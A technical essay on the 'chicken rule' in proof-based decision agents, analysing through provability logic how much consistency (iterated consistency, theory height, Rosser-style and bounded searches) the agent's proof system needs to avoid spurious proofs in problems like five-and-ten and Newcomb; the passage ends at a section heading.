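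Nisan's proof about the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates this. Two copies of the agent play each other, and each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Each agent checks defection first. Nisan wants PA to prove that the two players always act alike, since this lets each conclude that cooperating scores higher. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so the proof inside PA also has to cover the case where PA is inconsistent.

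The proof therefore has three cases. If PA is inconsistent, both players defect, because they check defection first. If PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, both cooperate, because they check cooperation second. Otherwise, Nisan shows by a separate argument that the players still act alike.

Nisan then repeats the proof with the payoffs of cooperation and defection exchanged, so that mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation gives 0. The players still defect if PA is inconsistent, and still cooperate if PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, even though cooperation is now worse for both.

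The comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* contain a more general version of the same observation. If all the players use the same S and one player's second check fires, then every other player's does too. This holds even if their payoffs are quite different, because the flaw is in the S they share.

With two actions, a designer can't order the checks so that the agent takes a harmless action whichever flaw makes the rule fire. An inconsistent S makes the agent take the first action on the list, and T makes it take the second. If a2 is disastrous, putting it second protects against inconsistency but not against T, and putting it first does the reverse. On a longer list, the designer could put the disastrous action last, where neither of these flaws would lead to it, but an axiom that rules out that action would still make the agent take it.

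### Would anyone use an unsound system?

One could object that no sensible designer would give an agent the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Almost nobody doubts that PA is sound, and the agent could just use PA. Benson-Tilsen uses PA and defends the rule as safe "assuming PA is sound".

This is a good answer for the toy problems, where S only has to reason about numbers and about programs whose code it has in full. But in his reply to Misha's objection, Slepnev wrote that all the axioms of S must be true statements about the universe. In his Newcomb program, the universe is a few lines of code, and S has the correct code by assumption. An agent in the physical world would also need axioms about things it can't read off any source code, such as what a box contains, how reliable a predictor is, or which other machines run the same program. Some of these axioms would probably be false.

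Most false axioms of this kind would not trigger the rule. If S contains a false axiom about yesterday's weather, the agent may make a bad choice, but S still won't prove anything about which action the agent takes. Such axioms can do more damage in two ways.

Recorded observations can make the agent's proof system S inconsistent by contradicting each other. Suppose two thermometers recorded 20 and 21 degrees at the same place and time, and S contains both readings as exact facts. S also proves that 20 and 21 are different numbers, so it is inconsistent. The agent then takes the first action on its list in every decision it faces, including decisions that have nothing to do with temperature.

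The other is by implying something about the agent's own action. A commenter on Slepnev's post asked whether an agent that sees a copy of itself act in exactly the same situation could then prove that it would do the same. The commenter noticed that the agent knows what the copy did, which the copy didn't know, but thought this difference was only "additive", meaning that the agent can still prove whatever the copy could.

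The extra knowledge is enough to change the action. Suppose the copy used PA and took a1, while the agent's S is PA plus two axioms, "the copy took a1" and "I take the same action as the copy". S then proves A()=a1, and therefore A()≠a2, so the rule fires and the agent takes a2. As in case 3, the axioms of S can't all be true if PA is sound. The copy did take a1, so the false axiom must be the one about taking the same action. The copy didn't have these two axioms, so it wasn't an exact copy, and treating it as one costs the agent a million.

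The commenter's example was Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard problem in decision theory. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for payment on arrival. The driver is good at predicting people and only takes those who will pay. Suppose the agent is the traveller and has reached town. Its S contains the axioms "the driver only takes people who will pay" and "the driver took me". From these, S proves that the agent pays and therefore doesn't refuse, so the chicken rule makes the agent refuse.

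The first axiom is a reasonable generalisation that may have been true of every traveller until this one. It becomes false because the agent uses it as an axiom, not because anyone has made a mistake in arithmetic. If the driver were infallible, the driver would have foreseen the refusal and left the agent in the desert, so the second axiom would be false instead.

The updateless theory that the chicken rule was meant to serve partly addresses this problem. In Wei Dai's formulation, as Benson-Tilsen describes it, the agent chooses a policy that specifies an action for each thing it might observe. It doesn't have to add "the driver took me" to its axioms, because it can decide in advance what to do if the driver takes it. This deals with false theorems that arise from adding observations to S, but not with axioms that were false from the start. For example, S might include an axiom that a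 machine next door runs the agent's program and always returns a1, when the machine in fact runs an older version.

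## How much consistency does the proof system need?

Slepnev's corrected theorem assumes that S is sound. The theory T, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, shows that consistency alone is not enough. The exact requirement lies between the two, and for an agent with two actions it follows from a lemma Nisan proved in February 2012. The chicken rule never fires if and only if PA plus the axiom Con(PA) is consistent.

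### An agent written in arithmetic

Nisan's agent is a formula of PA, so it needs no oracle. The formula takes two inputs. One is the code number of a world, which is itself a formula that yields a pair of payoffs, and the other is an index that tells the agent which of the two payoffs is its own. For a fixed world and index, let A() be the agent's output and U() its own payoff. The output is C (cooperate) or D (defect), according to four clauses:

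1. If PA proves A()≠D, then A()=D.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves A()≠C, then A()=C.
3. Otherwise, if there are numbers a > b such that PA proves "A()=C implies U()=a, and A()=D implies U()=b", then A()=C.
4. Otherwise, A()=D.

Clauses 1 and 2 are the chicken rule, which checks D first. Clause 3 is the deliberation step. Clause 4 is a default that makes Nisan's agent defect where Slepnev's agent gives up because it can't find the payoffs.

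The box means "PA proves", so each clause refers to the code number of a sentence about A itself. The diagonal lemma, used in the proof of Löb's theorem to produce a self-referring sentence, also produces a formula that fits this circular description. Nisan at first called an early version of the function computable, but withdrew the claim after a commenter challenged it, because no computation can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. Another commenter objected that clause 3 puts "there are numbers a > b" in front of the box, although the box applies to the code number of one definite sentence. Nisan replied that the clause refers to the sentence we get by writing the numerals for a and b into a template, and that PA has a formula for calculating that sentence's code number.

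### Four facts about playing chicken

Nisan's lemma has four parts. PA proves all of them, for every world and index. In this subsection the box means provability in PA.

1. □(A()≠D) → □⊥
2. □⊥ → A()=D
3. □(A()≠C) → □□⊥
4. □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥ → A()=C

**Part 1.** Suppose PA proves A()≠D. Then PA also proves that it proves this, so by clause 1 it proves A()=D, which contradicts A()≠D.

**Part 2.** An inconsistent PA proves everything, including A()≠D. By clause 1, the agent defects.

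**Part 3.** Suppose PA proves A()≠C. Then PA proves that the second check succeeds. If the first check failed, clause 2 would give A()=C, a contradiction. PA therefore proves that the first check succeeds, which means □(A()≠D). By part 1, PA proves □⊥.

**Part 4.** Suppose PA proves □⊥. By part 2 it proves A()=D, and hence A()≠C, so the second check succeeds. If PA is also consistent, the first check fails by part 1, and the agent cooperates.

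If □□⊥ is false, then □⊥ is false too, because □⊥ implies □□⊥ by P3. Parts 1 and 3 then imply that both checks fail. If □□⊥ is true, one of the checks succeeds, the first if PA is inconsistent and the second if it isn't. So the rule fires exactly when □□⊥ is true.

The sentence □□⊥ means that PA proves its own inconsistency. PA proves ¬Con(PA) exactly when adding Con(PA) to it gives a contradiction, so the rule never fires if and only if PA + Con(PA) is consistent. If PA is sound, this condition holds, because Con(PA) is then true and a system whose axioms are all true proves no contradiction.

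Nisan applies the lemma to a world that gives payoff a for cooperating and b for defecting. PA proves both payoffs from the definition of the world. If PA also proved a different payoff for cooperating, it would prove A()≠C, which part 3 rules out as long as PA + Con(PA) is consistent. Part 1 likewise rules out a second payoff for defecting. The agent therefore finds one payoff for each action and cooperates exactly when a > b.

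This is the argument of Slepnev's second lemma for Newcomb's problem, with a weaker assumption in place of soundness. The weaker assumption also lets an observer prove that the agent takes one box, and the proof doesn't need the ordinary set theory that a commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested. If S is PA, then PA with the extra axiom ¬□□⊥ is enough. In that system we can prove that both checks fail and that S proves the two natural payoffs and no others, so A()=1. Soundness cannot be such an axiom, because arithmetic has no formula for truth and therefore no sentence that means "everything PA proves is true".

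### Why consistency protects only the first action

In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one participant claimed that consistency was enough for every action. They first proved the equivalent of part 1, that S is inconsistent if it proves that the agent won't take the first action it checks. They then said that the proof carried over to all later actions "by looking at the first one that yields a contradiction". Another commenter tried to write this out for two actions and could prove only that S + Con(S) would be inconsistent. The first participant conceded that this was a real gap in the argument.

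Part 1 works because nothing comes before the first check. Suppose S proves A()≠a2, where a2 is the second action on the list. As in Misha's objection to Slepnev, S can't derive A()=a2 without proving that the first check failed, which by parts 1 and 2 is equivalent to proving Con(S).

S proves that A()≠a2 and that the second check succeeds, so it also proves that the first check succeeded. By part 1, it then proves □⊥. This means S proves its own inconsistency, which isn't itself a contradiction. T is in this position, so the agent that uses T takes the second action on its list.

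The words "its own consistency" need care, because Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that PA's consistency is a weaker claim than the formula Con(PA). He identifies PA's consistency with an infinite series of statements, one for each number, that the number isn't the code of a derivation of a contradiction in PA. PA proves every statement in the series but doesn't prove Con(PA), which covers all numbers at once.

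Even if we accept Artemov's account of consistency, his series of statements doesn't help the agent. T proves every statement of that kind about its own proofs, because each is true and a finite calculation can check it. The second check still succeeds. To refute A()≠a2, S has to exclude every possible proof of A()≠a1 at once, which requires the consistency formula.

The question of soundness or consistency came up again in a later online discussion about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a deterministic program did something other than what it does. One participant wrote that PA can't prove A()≠1 because the agent uses the chicken rule. Another replied that this seemed to need the soundness of PA, and asked whether PA itself could show that a proof of A()≠1 would make PA inconsistent. The first participant answered with the derivation above, from A()≠1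 to □(A()≠1) to A()=1, and admitted skipping too much.

That answer is correct if 1 is the first action checked. But the participant added that the same argument was also needed to show that the agent gets as far as comparing payoffs. The agent gets that far only if every check fails, and with two actions the consistency of PA doesn't guarantee this. The gap makes no practical difference if we take PA to be sound, but it would matter if we replaced PA with a system that we believed only to be consistent.

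### More than two actions

Nisan's post ends with open questions, including how to extend the agent to n or infinitely many actions and what happens with theories other than PA. For the chicken rule, the two-action proof extends to all of these cases, and this section gives the generalisation.

Let S be any extension of PA that contains a correct description of the agent, and let the agent check a1, a2, ..., an in that order. From here on, the box means provability in S. Write □ₖ⊥ for ⊥ with k boxes in front, so that □₁⊥ is □⊥ and □₂⊥ is □□⊥. A check *succeeds* if S proves that the agent doesn't take the action in question, whether or not the agent gets as far as asking. Let Fₖ be the sentence "at least one of the first k checks succeeds". The claim is that, for every k up to n,

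Fₖ ↔ □ₖ⊥,

and that S itself can prove this.

**One check.** If S is inconsistent, it proves A()≠a1. If S proves A()≠a1, it is inconsistent, by the argument of part 1.

**From k checks to k + 1.** Assume that S has proved the equivalence for k.

Suppose first that □ₖ₊₁⊥ is true. Then S proves □ₖ⊥ and, by the assumption, Fₖ. If one of the first k checks succeeds, the agent returns one of the first k actions, so S proves that it doesn't return action k + 1. Check k + 1 therefore succeeds, and Fₖ₊₁ is true.

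Suppose that Fₖ₊₁ is true. If one of the first k checks succeeds, □ₖ⊥ is true, and P3 gives □ₖ₊₁⊥. Otherwise, check k + 1 succeeds. S then proves that the agent doesn't take action k + 1, and it also proves that this check succeeds. From this and the agent's code, S proves that either an earlier check succeeds or the agent takes action k + 1. S therefore proves Fₖ, and hence □ₖ⊥. Since □ₖ₊₁⊥ means that S proves □ₖ⊥, it is true in this case too.

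Each step uses only the laws of the box and the agent's code, so S can carry out the whole argument, and the equivalence for k + 1 becomes a theorem of S that the next step can use. The proof doesn't depend on the payoffs or on what the agent does after the last check.

With n actions, then, the rule never fires if and only if □ₙ⊥ is false. This is n-fold iterated consistency, which means that S is consistent, S + Con(S) is consistent, and so on through n systems, where each system after the first is the previous one plus the statement that the previous one is consistent. The table gives the first three cases. For each case, the last column shows a system that meets the condition for any smaller number of actions but not for that number (assuming that PA is sound).

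| Number of actions | The rule never fires exactly when | In terms of consistency | A system that fails here first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □⊥ is false | S is consistent | any inconsistent system; the agent takes a1 |
| 2 | □□⊥ is false | S + Con(S) is consistent | PA + "PA is inconsistent"; the agent takes a2 |
| 3 | □□□⊥ is false | S + Con(S + Con(S)) is consistent | PA + "PA proves that PA is inconsistent"; the agent takes a3 |

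The third row contains only two nested consistency statements because the inner one is redundant. If S + Con(S) is consistent, then so is S, and S can prove this implication.

An agent with more actions therefore needs a better proof system. If the agent that chooses between five dollars and ten uses the system in the last row, which we can call R, it runs only two checks, both fail, and it takes the ten. If we add a third action, burning both bills, to the end of the list, the third check succeeds and the agent burns the money, even though the first two actions and their payoffs are unchanged.

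For an infinite list, the condition is that □ₖ⊥ is false for every k. The deliberation step could also fail on such a list, because an infinite set of payoffs may have no largest member.

### The height of a theory

The quantity that matters here is the height of S, a term from provability logic, which studies the laws of the box. The height is the smallest k for which S proves □ₖ⊥, where □₀⊥ is ⊥ itself. If there is no such k, the height is infinite. An inconsistent system has height 0, T has height 1, R has height 2, and a sound system has infinite height.

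Because □ₖ₊₁⊥ means that S proves □ₖ⊥, we can restate the result for n actions in terms of the height h of S. If n ≤ h, the chicken rule never fires. If n > h, it fires and the agent takes action number h + 1. The agent therefore takes the same action with any two systems of the same finite height, provided the list of actions is long enough for the rule to fire, even if the systems disagree about almost everything else.

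Height has a similar role in provability logic. The laws that S proves about its own provability depend only on its height. A law, such as P2 or P3, must hold for every choice of sentences φ and ψ. All systems of infinite height prove the same laws. A system of height h proves those laws, □ₕ⊥, and whatever follows from them together.

The height also explains what went wrong when the designer added an axiom forbidding one of the agent's actions. If PA is sound and we add the axiom that the agent never takes the k-th action on its list, the agent takes that action. By the rule just given, the enlarged system must have height k − 1. Forbidding the first action gives height 0, so the system is inconsistent. Forbidding the second gives height 1, which is why that system has the same theorems as T. Forbidding the hundredth gives height 99, so the system is consistent and would cause no trouble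 in an agent with ninety-nine actions or fewer.

Forbidding an action far down the list is no safer. The resulting system has a greater height, but the list has to be long enough to contain the forbidden action, so it is always one action too long for the system.

### Between consistency and soundness

Iterated consistency has infinitely many degrees, each strictly stronger than the one before. The systems in the table separate the first few, and for any k, adding to PA the sentence "□ₖ⊥" about PA gives a system of height k. Even a system with all the degrees can be unsound.

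The next condition up is 1-consistency, which rules out false theorems of the form "there is a number with property P", where P is checkable. Every 1-consistent system S has infinite height. S doesn't prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. But □⊥ has the form above, since it means that some number codes a proof of ⊥. So S doesn't prove □⊥ either, and □□⊥ is false. The same reasoning works for every further box.

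The converse fails. Let Z be PA with the added axiom that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is inconsistent, and assume that ZFC is in fact consistent. Then Z proves a false sentence of the kind that 1-consistency forbids, but it still has infinite height. Suppose instead that Z proved □ₖ⊥ for some k, where the box refers to Z. Then PA would prove "if □ₖ⊥ is false, ZFC is consistent". ZFC proves everything PA does, and it also proves that □ₖ⊥ is false (by induction on k, using the fact that ZFC proves PA sound). ZFC would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

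An agent that uses Z never has to act on the chicken rule, no matter how many actions it has, so the rule doesn't need soundness or even 1-consistency. Soundness is stronger than 1-consistency, because some 1-consistent systems prove false sentences of more complicated forms. For example, if PA is sound, then PA with the added axiom that PA isn't 1-consistent is itself 1-consistent, but the added axiom is false.

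These distinctions don't change the practical verdict for the agent that uses PA, because PA satisfies every condition in the hierarchy if it is sound. They matter for an agent whose S contains further axioms, some of them false. The false axioms can lower the height of S to some k ≥ 1 only if they imply □ₖ⊥, which is a specific claim about proofs in S. A false axiom about the agent's own action can therefore trigger the rule, but one about the weather doesn't.

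However, S can't verify its own height. For any n ≥ 1, ¬□ₙ⊥ implies Con(S), so S can't prove it if S is consistent. S can prove that its rule fires if and only if □ₙ⊥ is true, but only a stronger system can prove that □ₙ⊥ is false.

### When the rule never fires and the agent still chooses badly

Even when the chicken rule is harmless, S may be wrong about other things that the deliberation step depends on. This isn't a problem for an agent that uses Z in Newcomb's problem. It takes only the closed box, because Z's false axiom about set theory doesn't affect the comparison of payoffs. Z contains PA, so it proves the two natural payoffs from the code of U. It proves no others because its height is infinite and a second payoff for either action would yield a proof that the agent doesn't take that action.

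In general, iterated consistency protects against wrong payoffs when S can prove the correct ones. If U's code determines each action's payoff and S can prove it, S can't also prove a wrong payoff for the same action without triggering the rule. If S can't prove the correct payoff, it may prove a wrong one without contradicting itself.

Here is a universe in which that happens. The agent again chooses between five dollars and ten, but the ten is paid only if PA + Con(PA) is consistent. The universe program can consult the oracle, so it can find this out by asking whether PA proves its own inconsistency:

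```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    if PA proves "PA is inconsistent": return 0
    return 10
```

If PA is sound, the oracle answers no, and the agent gets 10 by taking the ten. Now suppose the agent's proof system S is R, which is PA plus the axiom that PA proves its own inconsistency. This axiom is written □_PA□_PA⊥, where □_PA means "provable in PA".

The rule doesn't fire, which takes two steps to show. First, R is inconsistent only if PA is. If R were inconsistent, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove ¬□_PA□_PA⊥. From this it would prove ¬□_PA⊥, which states PA's own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem PA would be inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so any system that contains PA can infer "PA is inconsistent" from "R is inconsistent".

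Second, R doesn't prove that R is inconsistent. If it did, it would also prove □_PA⊥. Since R is only PA with one more axiom, PA would then prove

□_PA□_PA⊥ → □_PA⊥.

This is the premise of Löb's theorem, with □_PA⊥ in place of φ. PA would therefore prove □_PA⊥, which is false if PA is sound. So R doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and for an agent with two actions both checks fail.

The agent now looks for payoffs and finds a proof of "A()=5 implies U()=5" from the first line of U. R also proves "A()=10 implies U()=0" by combining its false axiom with the second line. R proves no other payoff for either action, because that would have triggered the rule. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.

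This mistake differs from the ones that the chicken rule causes. It depends on the payoffs, not on the order of the checks. If the second line of U returned 6 instead of 0, the agent would compare 5 with 6 and take the ten. The agent would also take the ten if the false axiom were replaced with its negation, so that S was PA plus the axiom that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, because it would then prove that the ten pays 10.

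The proof that the ten pays nothing also differs from the spurious proofs that misled the unprotected agent. It relies on a false axiom of R about what the oracle will answer, and makes no use of what the agent does.

Iterating consistency further doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the universe pays the ten dollars only if ZFC is consistent, and the agent uses Z as its proof system. Z has infinite height, so the rule never fires, however many actions the agent has. But Z still proves that taking the ten pays nothing, so if ZFC is consistent, the agent passes up ten dollars for five.

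## Can the rule be rearranged so that plain consistency is enough?

With n actions, the chicken rule needs n-fold iterated consistency, because S can't prove that the earlier checks fail without proving its own consistency. A designer could try either to rearrange the agent so that S doesn't need such a proof or to supply the proof.

### Acting on the first refutation

Call a proof of A()≠a a *refutation* of the action a. Slepnev's agent asks about the actions one at a time. In a LessWrong comment thread from 2013, one participant wondered why it has to. The agent could look through all the theorems of PA and return a as soon as it came to a refutation of any action a. With an oracle to prevent an endless search, the program is:

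```
def A():
    if S refutes at least one action:
        go through the proofs of S in a fixed order
        return the action that the first refutation is about
    otherwise, find the payoff of each action and take the best
```

Suppose the rule fires, and the first refutation is a proof p of A()≠a2. Only finitely many proofs come before p, so S can prove that none of them refutes an action and that p refutes a2. S then proves A()=a2 from the agent's code. But p proves A()≠a2, so S is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent S refutes every action, so the rule fires exactly when S is inconsistent, however many actions are on the list.

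The rearranged rule fixes the agent that uses T, the consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. This agent lost a million under Slepnev's rule. T still proves that refutations exist, but it can't prove which action the first one is about. Since T is consistent, the rule doesn't fire. The agent finds only the natural payoffs, 10 and −1,000,000, and takes a1.

The logician J. Barkley Rosser used the same trick in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that a suitable S leaves some sentence undecided. Gödel's sentence g is equivalent to its own unprovability. A consistent S can't prove g, but it might prove ¬g, and with it the false sentence □g, so Gödel needed an assumption stronger than consistency. Rosser used a sentence r that is equivalent to "every proof of r has an earlier proof of ¬r". If a consistent S proved r, it could also prove that none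 of the finitely many earlier proofs is a proof of ¬r, and so prove ¬r. If it proved ¬r, it could also prove that no proof of r comes earlier, and so prove r. Either way S would be inconsistent, so a consistent S proves neither.

The statement that the agent takes a particular action can be a Rosser sentence. Suppose there are only two actions and the agent takes a2 whenever the rule doesn't fire. Then A()=a2 holds exactly when every refutation of a1 comes after some refutation of a2. Since refuting a1 amounts to proving A()=a2, this is Rosser's sentence with A()=a2 as r. Under Slepnev's rule, A()=a2 was a Gödel sentence when a designer added an axiom forbidding a2.

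The axiom A()≠a2 still does harm. If S contains it, S has a one-line refutation of a2, so the rule fires and S is inconsistent. Under Slepnev's rule, the corresponding system was consistent. If the agent searches proofs from shortest to longest, it will probably find the one-line refutation first and take a2, the forbidden action.

The main drawback is that the agent's behaviour now depends on the order of the proofs. The participant who suggested the variant asked what would happen to two otherwise identical agents that used different orders. According to the reply, they should be fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma if PA can prove that the first refutation in each list is about the same action. Otherwise, PA can't rule out that the two agents act differently.

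Giving both agents the same order doesn't fully remove the problem. *Extensional Independence* (2025) answers a question from the logician Joel Hamkins about constructions like Rosser's. He wanted a formula that turns any sentence φ into a sentence that PA + φ neither proves nor refutes, provided PA + φ is consistent. It had to be *extensional*, meaning that if PA proves two inputs equivalent, it also proves their outputs equivalent. The paper shows that no such formula exists.

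For the two-action agent with S = PA + φ, the sentence "the agent takes a1" is undecided in S whenever S is consistent. It therefore can't be extensional in φ, which means that there are two versions of the extra axiom that PA proves equivalent, but PA can't prove that the two resulting agents act alike, even though their systems have the same theorems. Slepnev's rule avoids this because whether it fires, and for which action, depends only on the height of S. But the theorem applies to any two-action agent whose choice is undecided in every consistent system of this form, so no version of the rule can get that guarantee from plain consistency and still be extensional.

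### Searching up to a length limit

An agent can also look for refutations only up to some length N, which Nesov calls the finite diagonal step. This needs no oracle, and the agent can go back to checking the actions one at a time, because S can now prove that a search failed. If a1 has no refutation up to length N, S can prove this by listing every string up to that length and checking that none of them is a refutation of a1.

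Suppose the search for a1 fails and the search for a2 succeeds. The agent then returns a2, and a complete record of its run gives a proof in S that A()=a2. This proof and the refutation together form a contradiction in S that is only slightly longer than the record. Nesov's argument assumes that S is sound, but the rule will not fire as long as S has no contradiction up to roughly the length of the record. This condition is weaker than consistency, because it allows S to contain a longer contradiction.

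The record can be enormous even for N = 100. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of that length, so the record has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. S may have shorter proofs of the same facts. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, a later post by Slepnev, found papers on statements of the form "there is no contradiction of length up to n". ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, proves each such statement about itself, with a proof whose length grows only polynomially with n.

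If S is similar, it doesn't need to list all the strings. A refutation of a1 within the limit would make the agent take a1, which would give a contradiction in S not vastly longer than N. So S can prove that the first search fails by proving that it has no contradiction up to that length. The rule is then harmless if S has no contradiction of length up to some polynomial in N.

This condition still excludes the agent with the conflicting thermometer readings. Its contradiction is only a few lines long, so any useful limit allows a refutation of the first action on the list. The limit helps only with contradictions that are too long for the agent to find.

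T passes the test if PA is consistent. T proves that a refutation of a1 exists, but also that none exists up to length N, so T can no longer conclude that the agent takes a1. Artemov (2019) explains how both can hold. Some structures satisfy all the axioms of PA but also contain infinite numbers. When PA fails to exclude a proof of a contradiction, the code of that proof is one of these infinite numbers, which are larger than any limit a programmer can write down.

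When the rule uses an oracle, a sound S never proves what the agent will do, but with the limit instead, S always proves it eventually. This is because the agent is then an ordinary program that stops, and S can prove the result by simulating the program. As Nesov says, the agent only has to avoid predicting its decision before making it.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't by itself make the rule unnecessary. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If S proves, for all k, that "p(k) has a proof of length up to f(k)" implies p(k), then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

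Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by looking for a proof, up to length k, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. When two copies play each other, both find a proof and cooperate, provided k is large. This is surprising because each copy seems to be waiting for the other, and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch had asked all got the answer wrong at first.

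The same theorem can lead an unprotected agent to make the worse choice in the five-and-ten universe. Let p(k) be "the agent with limit k takes the five". If S can prove that a short enough proof of p(k) would lead the agent to value the ten at 0 and take the five, then for large k the agent does take the five. A larger limit makes this more likely because the Löbian proof can fit within it.

### Can the agent set its own limit?

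In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called such a limit "a magic constant in the code". The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* instead computes its limit from the proofs it finds:

1. Search for proofs of "A()=a implies U()=u" until there is at least one for every action a.
2. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs. Search for refutations shorter than 10^L, and if one turns up, take the action it refutes.
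3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten universe first finds a spurious proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0". The proof has to state its conclusion, which involves the code of U, so its length L is probably at least the length of that code. The natural proof that taking the ten pays 10 follows almost directly from the code and should be far shorter than 10^L. Combining the two proofs gives a refutation of the action 10 that is also well within the limit, so the agent takes the ten.

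Slepnev concludes that S would then be unsound, but it would also be inconsistent. The agent reached its decision in finitely many steps, so S can prove A()=10 from a record of the run, which contradicts the refutation. Plain consistency is therefore enough here too. As Nesov describes the method, the agent takes the first payoff argument it finds and then has to "actively defend it against any close competition".

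One commenter asked why the limit has to grow so fast, since L + 1 seemed to be enough. A reply pointed out that a proof of a different payoff might then be only ten symbols longer than the first, and that so small a difference is no reason to prefer either proof. Another reply conceded that L + 1 should work in practice, and said the faster growth was partly for reassurance and partly to make the agent easier to analyse. Faster growth also has a drawback if S may be inconsistent, because a longer search is more likely to find a contradiction.

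The rule does not entirely remove the magic constant, because someone still has to choose the function 10^L. The agent can fail if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural ones, because the natural proofs then exceed the limit. Slepnev thought such cases probably existed but hadn't constructed one. The proof that the agent succeeds also depends on how U is written, and may no longer hold if a longer, equivalent program replaces U.

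### Adding an axiom that S is consistent

Slepnev's original rule would work with plain consistency if S could prove Con(S), since S could then prove that the first check fails. The obvious remedy is to make Con(S) an axiom of S. This is circular, but the diagonal lemma gives us a sentence equivalent to "PA together with this sentence is consistent", and we can add that sentence to PA.

The resulting S proves its own consistency in a few lines, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent and the added axiom is false. The agent therefore always takes the first action on its list. Logicians have constructed consistent arithmetics that prove their own consistency, but these are much weaker than PA. Some can't even prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

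A more cautious designer might start with a system S and give the agent S′ = S + Con(S). This isn't circular, because Con(S) is only about S, and if S is sound, so is S′. But the agent's rule now refers to S′, which doesn't prove Con(S′), so the original gap remains.

If S has finite height, adding Con(S) makes matters worse. S′ is inconsistent exactly when S proves □⊥, which is □□⊥ in the notation for S. Likewise, a statement with k boxes about S′ amounts to one with k + 1 boxes about S, so if S has height h ≥ 1, S′ has height h − 1. For example, an agent with two actions can use R, the earlier system of height 2, without triggering the rule. If the designer adds the true statement Con(R) to make the system more trustworthy, the height drops to 1, which causes the rule to fire, and the agent takes the second action on its list.

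If S has infinite height, S′ does too. The rule was already harmless, so the new axiom isn't needed.

### Deliberating in a stronger system

The last option is to use two systems. The agent applies the rule with S, and if the rule doesn't fire, it uses a stronger system S⁺ to compare payoffs. S⁺ must prove that the rule will not fire. For two actions, S⁺ can be S with the added axiom ¬□□⊥. For the agent that acts on the first refutation, S + Con(S) is enough. We can assume that both systems are sound. S⁺ can then correctly prove that the agent reaches the deliberation step and that its action depends on the payoffs it finds there.

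This knowledge lets spurious proofs back in. Take the five-and-ten agent that starts with the payoff 5 when it asks about the action 5, and with the payoff 0 when it asks about the action 10. It now puts these questions to an oracle for S⁺. Write □⁺φ for "S⁺ proves φ". Benson-Tilsen's derivation for the unprotected agent goes through again, with S⁺ in place of PA:

1. S⁺ ⊢ the chicken rule doesn't fire
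2. S⁺ ⊢ □⁺(A()=5) → □⁺(A()=10 → U()=0)
3. S⁺ ⊢ □⁺(A()=5) → the agent values the five at 5 and the ten at 0
4. S⁺ ⊢ □⁺(A()=5) → A()=5
5. S⁺ ⊢ A()=5

Only line 1 is new. Line 4 needs it to exclude the case where the agent acts on the rule, and the other steps work as before. Since S⁺ is sound, the agent takes the five dollars.

The rule can't prevent this, because it applies only when S refutes an action. S⁺ refutes the action 10, but S doesn't. For the derivation to work in S, S would have to prove line 1, and then it would prove its own consistency.

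An outside observer could use S⁺ without harm, but here the agent itself consults S⁺, so a theorem about the agent's choice becomes a reason for that choice.

This agent would be safe if it asked about the payoff 10 first, as the unprotected one was, but then the order of the questions would protect it and the rule would add nothing. The designer could instead extend the rule to refutations in S⁺. The agent would then be safe from spurious proofs, but S⁺ could no longer prove that the rule won't fire, since it would have to prove its own consistency. The check with S would also be redundant, because every proof in S is a proof in S⁺. The result is Slepnev's original agent, with S⁺ as its only proof system.

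The agent can safely reverse the roles, using the stronger system S⁺ for the rule and the weaker system S for the payoffs. Any refutation in S that could mislead the agent is also a refutation in S⁺, so the rule applies to it. But S⁺ must now meet the consistency requirement. If S⁺ is S + Con(S) and S has finite height, the height of S⁺ is one less than that of S, so a two-action agent that could safely use S for both purposes may lose a million by using S⁺ for the rule.

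## What goes wrong when the system is sound but cannot prove its own consistency?

If S is sound, Slepnev's original rule never fires. But S can't prove this, because if it could, it would also prove its own consistency. Any proof in S about what follows from an action therefore has to cover the case where the agent takes that action because of the rule, and this limits which payoffs S can prove.

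The limit is easiest to see in the models of S, the structures in which all its axioms are true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, S proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of S. Since S doesn't prove Con(S), □⊥ is true in some of its models, where a number larger than every standard natural number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Every sentence counts as provable in such a model, including A()≠a1, so the first check succeeds and the agent takes a1.

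If S proves "A()=a1 implies U()=u", this implication must be true in every model of S, including the one just described, where the agent takes a1. So u must be a1's payoff in that model. Likewise, any payoff S proves for a2 must match a2's payoff in the models where □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false, because there the second check succeeds and the agent takes a2. A sound S has such models, since otherwise it would prove □□⊥ → □⊥ and hence, by Löb's theorem, □⊥, which is false.

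In the five-and-ten universe none of this matters, because the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars in every model. Even so, Benja Fallenstein found the models an odd basis for a choice. The agent concludes that an action leads to u if U returns u in every model where the agent takes that action, and the chicken rule guarantees at least one such model for each action. But S also proves that the agent takes the ten unless the rule fires. The rule therefore fires in every model where the agent takes the five, so the agent judges that action entirely by models in which S has proved something false.

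This becomes a problem when something else in the universe also behaves differently in those cases, such as another agent.

### Two agents that check in different orders

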